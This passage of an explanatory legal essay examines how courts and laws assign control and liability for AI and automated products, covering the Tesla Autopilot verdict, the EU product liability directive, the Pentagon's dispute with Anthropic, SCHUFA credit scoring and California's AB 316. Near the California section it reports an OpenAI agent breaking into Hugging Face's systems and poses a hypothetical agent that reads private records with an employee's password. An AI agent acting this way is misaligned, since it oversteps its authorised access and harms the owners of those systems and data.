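CBT News reports that the jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault and that the car was not defective. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed. The appeal was pending in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) recorded a brief by business groups against the verdict. The groups objected that the verdict would oblige carmakers to adopt features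 that are not industry standard.

### Who could change the product

A carmaker may be able to change the software in a car it has already sold. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), on liability for defective products, makes this ability legally important. It counts software as a product and covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The older law still governs products marketed before that date.

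Under the Directive, a product is within the "manufacturer's control" if the manufacturer can supply software updates or upgrades, directly or through someone else. The term also covers components and modifications that the manufacturer adds, authorises or consents to.

Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software within their control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A company that sold a machine like Matthias's robot dog in the EU in 2027, and could still update it, probably could not escape liability by showing that the dog learned its dangerous behaviour after the sale. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective.

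The company's one other defence would be to prove that scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, though member states may remove it.

The British definition treats control as an activity, while the European one treats it mainly as a capacity. Under the Directive, a company that could send a safety update but never does still has control. This prevents manufacturers from avoiding liability by leaving their products alone, but it also broadens the meaning of "control", because a manufacturer that can send updates may still be unable to make a learning machine behave as it wants.

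In the United States, by contrast, a developer's continuing power over its product helped the government exclude the developer as a supplier. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon but refused to let it use the Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, and in March 2026 it designated the company a supply-chain risk.

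One of the two laws it relied on concerns the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold that designation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training a model to refuse certain tasks as manipulating it, whatever the motive.

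The court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The ruling did not depend on Anthropic being able to steer the model while the Pentagon was using it. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the deployed version. By Dennett's and Shepherd's definitions, training a model and being able to update it show influence over its general behaviour, but not control of what it does on a given day.

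The majority was more concerned with the Pentagon's own control. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the majority's view that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" as expected. The Pentagon could use the model for most purposes but needed Anthropic's cooperation for others, so it lacked independent control. Under this ruling, the government can exclude a supplier that uses its power to refuse.

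Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to punish an American company for openly building in safety restrictions. The National Law Review adds that the majority's reasoning could apply to any supplier that can update its software or cut off a customer who does not pay. This objection is serious because a test that nearly every software company fails does little to identify which ones are dangerous.

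A month earlier, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had set aside a parallel designation under a different law, which requires a threat from an "adversary". Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record of its reasons "slim" and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. The appeals court, by contrast, found no causal connection between those statements and the ban. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November.

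### Whose decision it was

Software that only gives advice raises a different problem, because the person who announces a decision may have added nothing to it. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving a negative report from SCHUFA, a German credit information company. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It added that its clients made the decisions.

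European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions. The rule applies if three conditions are met:

- There is a decision.
- It is based solely on automated processing of personal data.
- It has legal effects on the person, or affects her in a similarly significant way.

The Court of Justice held that when SCHUFA calculates a credit score, it makes a decision rather than merely supplying information if a third party "draws strongly" on the score. The court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), describes this reliance as giving the score a "determining role". The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

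The Court treated the score as the decision mainly so that applicants could get an explanation of it. An applicant is entitled to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If only the bank had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Under the ruling, the duty to explain falls on SCHUFA.

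Automated decisions are lawful if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards. Under any of these exceptions, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The Court left it to the German court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception, so the ruling did not settle OQ's case.

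Verfassungsblog (2023) says it is less clear that a score can be a decision, and notes that the Court relied on the German court's description of how banks behave. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* draws the broad conclusion that involving bank staff made no difference because they almost always followed the scores. On that reading, an institution cannot avoid the rule by adding an employee who approves whatever the program recommends.

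The EU's AI Act requires oversight that lets a person make a real decision. Providers of high-risk systems, which include most systems for assessing creditworthiness, must design them so that overseers can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard their output and stop them. But an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Even then, the power to disregard a score will protect applicants only if overseers notice when it is wrong, and professionals in experiments noticed only some of the time.

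### Who may not blame the machine

Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm cannot argue that the AI caused it autonomously, though the legislature did not define control. The provision began as the bill AB 316, and Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense* gives its effective date as 1 January 2026, so courts have had little time to interpret it.

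According to Mondaq, Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about fares for bereaved travellers, and the airline argued unsuccessfully that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity".

The statute prevents a company from arguing directly from Matthias's second premise to his conclusion. The company may be right that nobody controlled what its AI did, but that fact alone is not a defence. A claimant must still prove her case. In a negligence case, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, she has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused her injury. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, or show that someone else was at fault.

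Defendants may be able to revive part of the forbidden defence by arguing that the AI's behaviour was unforeseeable. Suppose the shoe shop's agent uses an employee's password to read private records. In California, the shop could not argue that the agent had acted by itself, but it could argue that nobody would have expected the agent to do this. That argument would be less convincing after July 2026, when OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face's systems.

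### One lender under four tests

Suppose a lender buys credit scores from an agency whose program learned its rules from earlier loans. The lender's clerk can approve or refuse any application, but she has always refused people who score below 60. She refuses a self-employed florist, who scores 55 because the program processes her irregular income incorrectly. No court would apply all of these laws to one case, but comparing their tests shows how differently they assign control.

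| Test | Who meets it | What the florist could get |
|---|---|---|
| Who was steering | The clerk, who could have approved the loan | Nothing from the British Act, which covers only vehicles |
| Who could change the product | The agency, if it can update the program | No compensation under the EU Directive, which does not cover refused loans |
| Whose decision it was | The agency, because its score determines the result | In the EU, an explanation of the score, and a right to contest it if an exception makes the scoring lawful |
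| Who may not blame the machine | The lender and the agency, if the program counts as AI | In California, a lawsuit in which neither can plead that the program acted autonomously |

The clerk has the clearest control by Dennett's definition, because she can put the application into either of its possible states. But holding her alone responsible would not help the florist much, since the clerk cannot explain the score or correct the program. The SCHUFA test serves the florist better because it reaches the agency, which can do both, although a right to an explanation does not entitle the florist to the loan.

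The SCHUFA test is also imprecise, because the Court gave no threshold for when a lender draws strongly on a score. Suppose 300 applicants score below 60 in a year. If the clerk approves three of them, the lender refuses 99 per cent, which surely counts as "almost all". If she approves 90, the lender refuses 70 per cent, and it is unclear whether it still draws strongly on the score.

A high rate of refusal, like a caseworker's low override rate, does not prove that the clerk has stopped using her own judgment. A court would also have to look at how long she spent on each file, or what she did when a score was plainly wrong. It would need such evidence to catch a lender that told its clerk to approve a few low scorers at random. Those approvals would make her look independent without helping the florist.

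The benefits caseworker is a harder case than the clerk, because a high risk score leads first to a request for documents, not a refusal. An official might argue that the request does not significantly affect the claimant. That would be plausible if nearly everyone could supply the documents in a day, but not if self-employed claimants regularly lost their housing support because they had no payslips to send.

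### Liability without control

Some laws hold people liable without any finding that they were in control. A 2018 British law made insurers liable for damage caused by automated vehicles (Truck and Bus Builder, *The UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, 2025), even though insurers do not steer the vehicles or write their software.

The EU Directive has a similar effect on some sellers. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the company that imports its product is also liable. If there is no importer or authorised representative in the EU, a business that stores and dispatches the product can be liable. If no liable business in the EU can be identified, a shop can be liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month of the injured person's request.

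The best argument for such rules is that an injured person needs compensation even if no one can establish who was in control. She must still prove that the product was defective and harmed her, but she does not have to prove that anyone was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it as long as she shows that it is likely.

These rules also spread the cost of crashes. If an insurer covers 100,000 automated vehicles, and they cause 20 serious crashes a year at an average cost of £250,000, the total is £5 million a year, or £50 per vehicle. An owner can afford £50 more easily than a victim can afford £250,000.

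EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, which reproduces the reasoning behind the proposed Directive, argues that a service such as the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system can affect safety as much as a physical part does. The proposal therefore extended liability without fault to such services, but only when they are within the manufacturer's control. Control may thus determine how far liability extends even when the law does not require fault.

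One objection is that it is unfair to make people pay for what they could not prevent. Under the Directive, a third party's fault does not reduce what a manufacturer owes the victim. Suppose a defective car and a careless driver together cause a bystander €300,000 of harm, and the manufacturer is 33 per cent responsible. The manufacturer would owe the bystander all €300,000, not just its €99,000 share. It could then try to recover the other €201,000 from the driver if national law allowed this, but it would bear the loss if the driver had no money.

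The rule is still defensible, because somebody has to bear that loss, and the bystander is the least able to insure against defects in other people's cars. A person can also pay compensation without accepting blame.

Another objection is that people may take less care if somebody else always pays. Insurers can charge careless customers more, and importers can demand better evidence of safety from their suppliers, but both depend on knowing who is careless. Liability may also discourage small developers. The Directive partly allows for this by excluding free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. It also lets a manufacturer agree not to pass the cost of a claim on to a small software company.

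These arguments justify compensation but not punishment. An insurer can reasonably pay for an injured person's medical care after a crash it did nothing to cause. It would be much harder to justify making that insurer pay punitive damages, like the $200 million in the Tesla case, because punishment implies that whoever pays has done something wrong.
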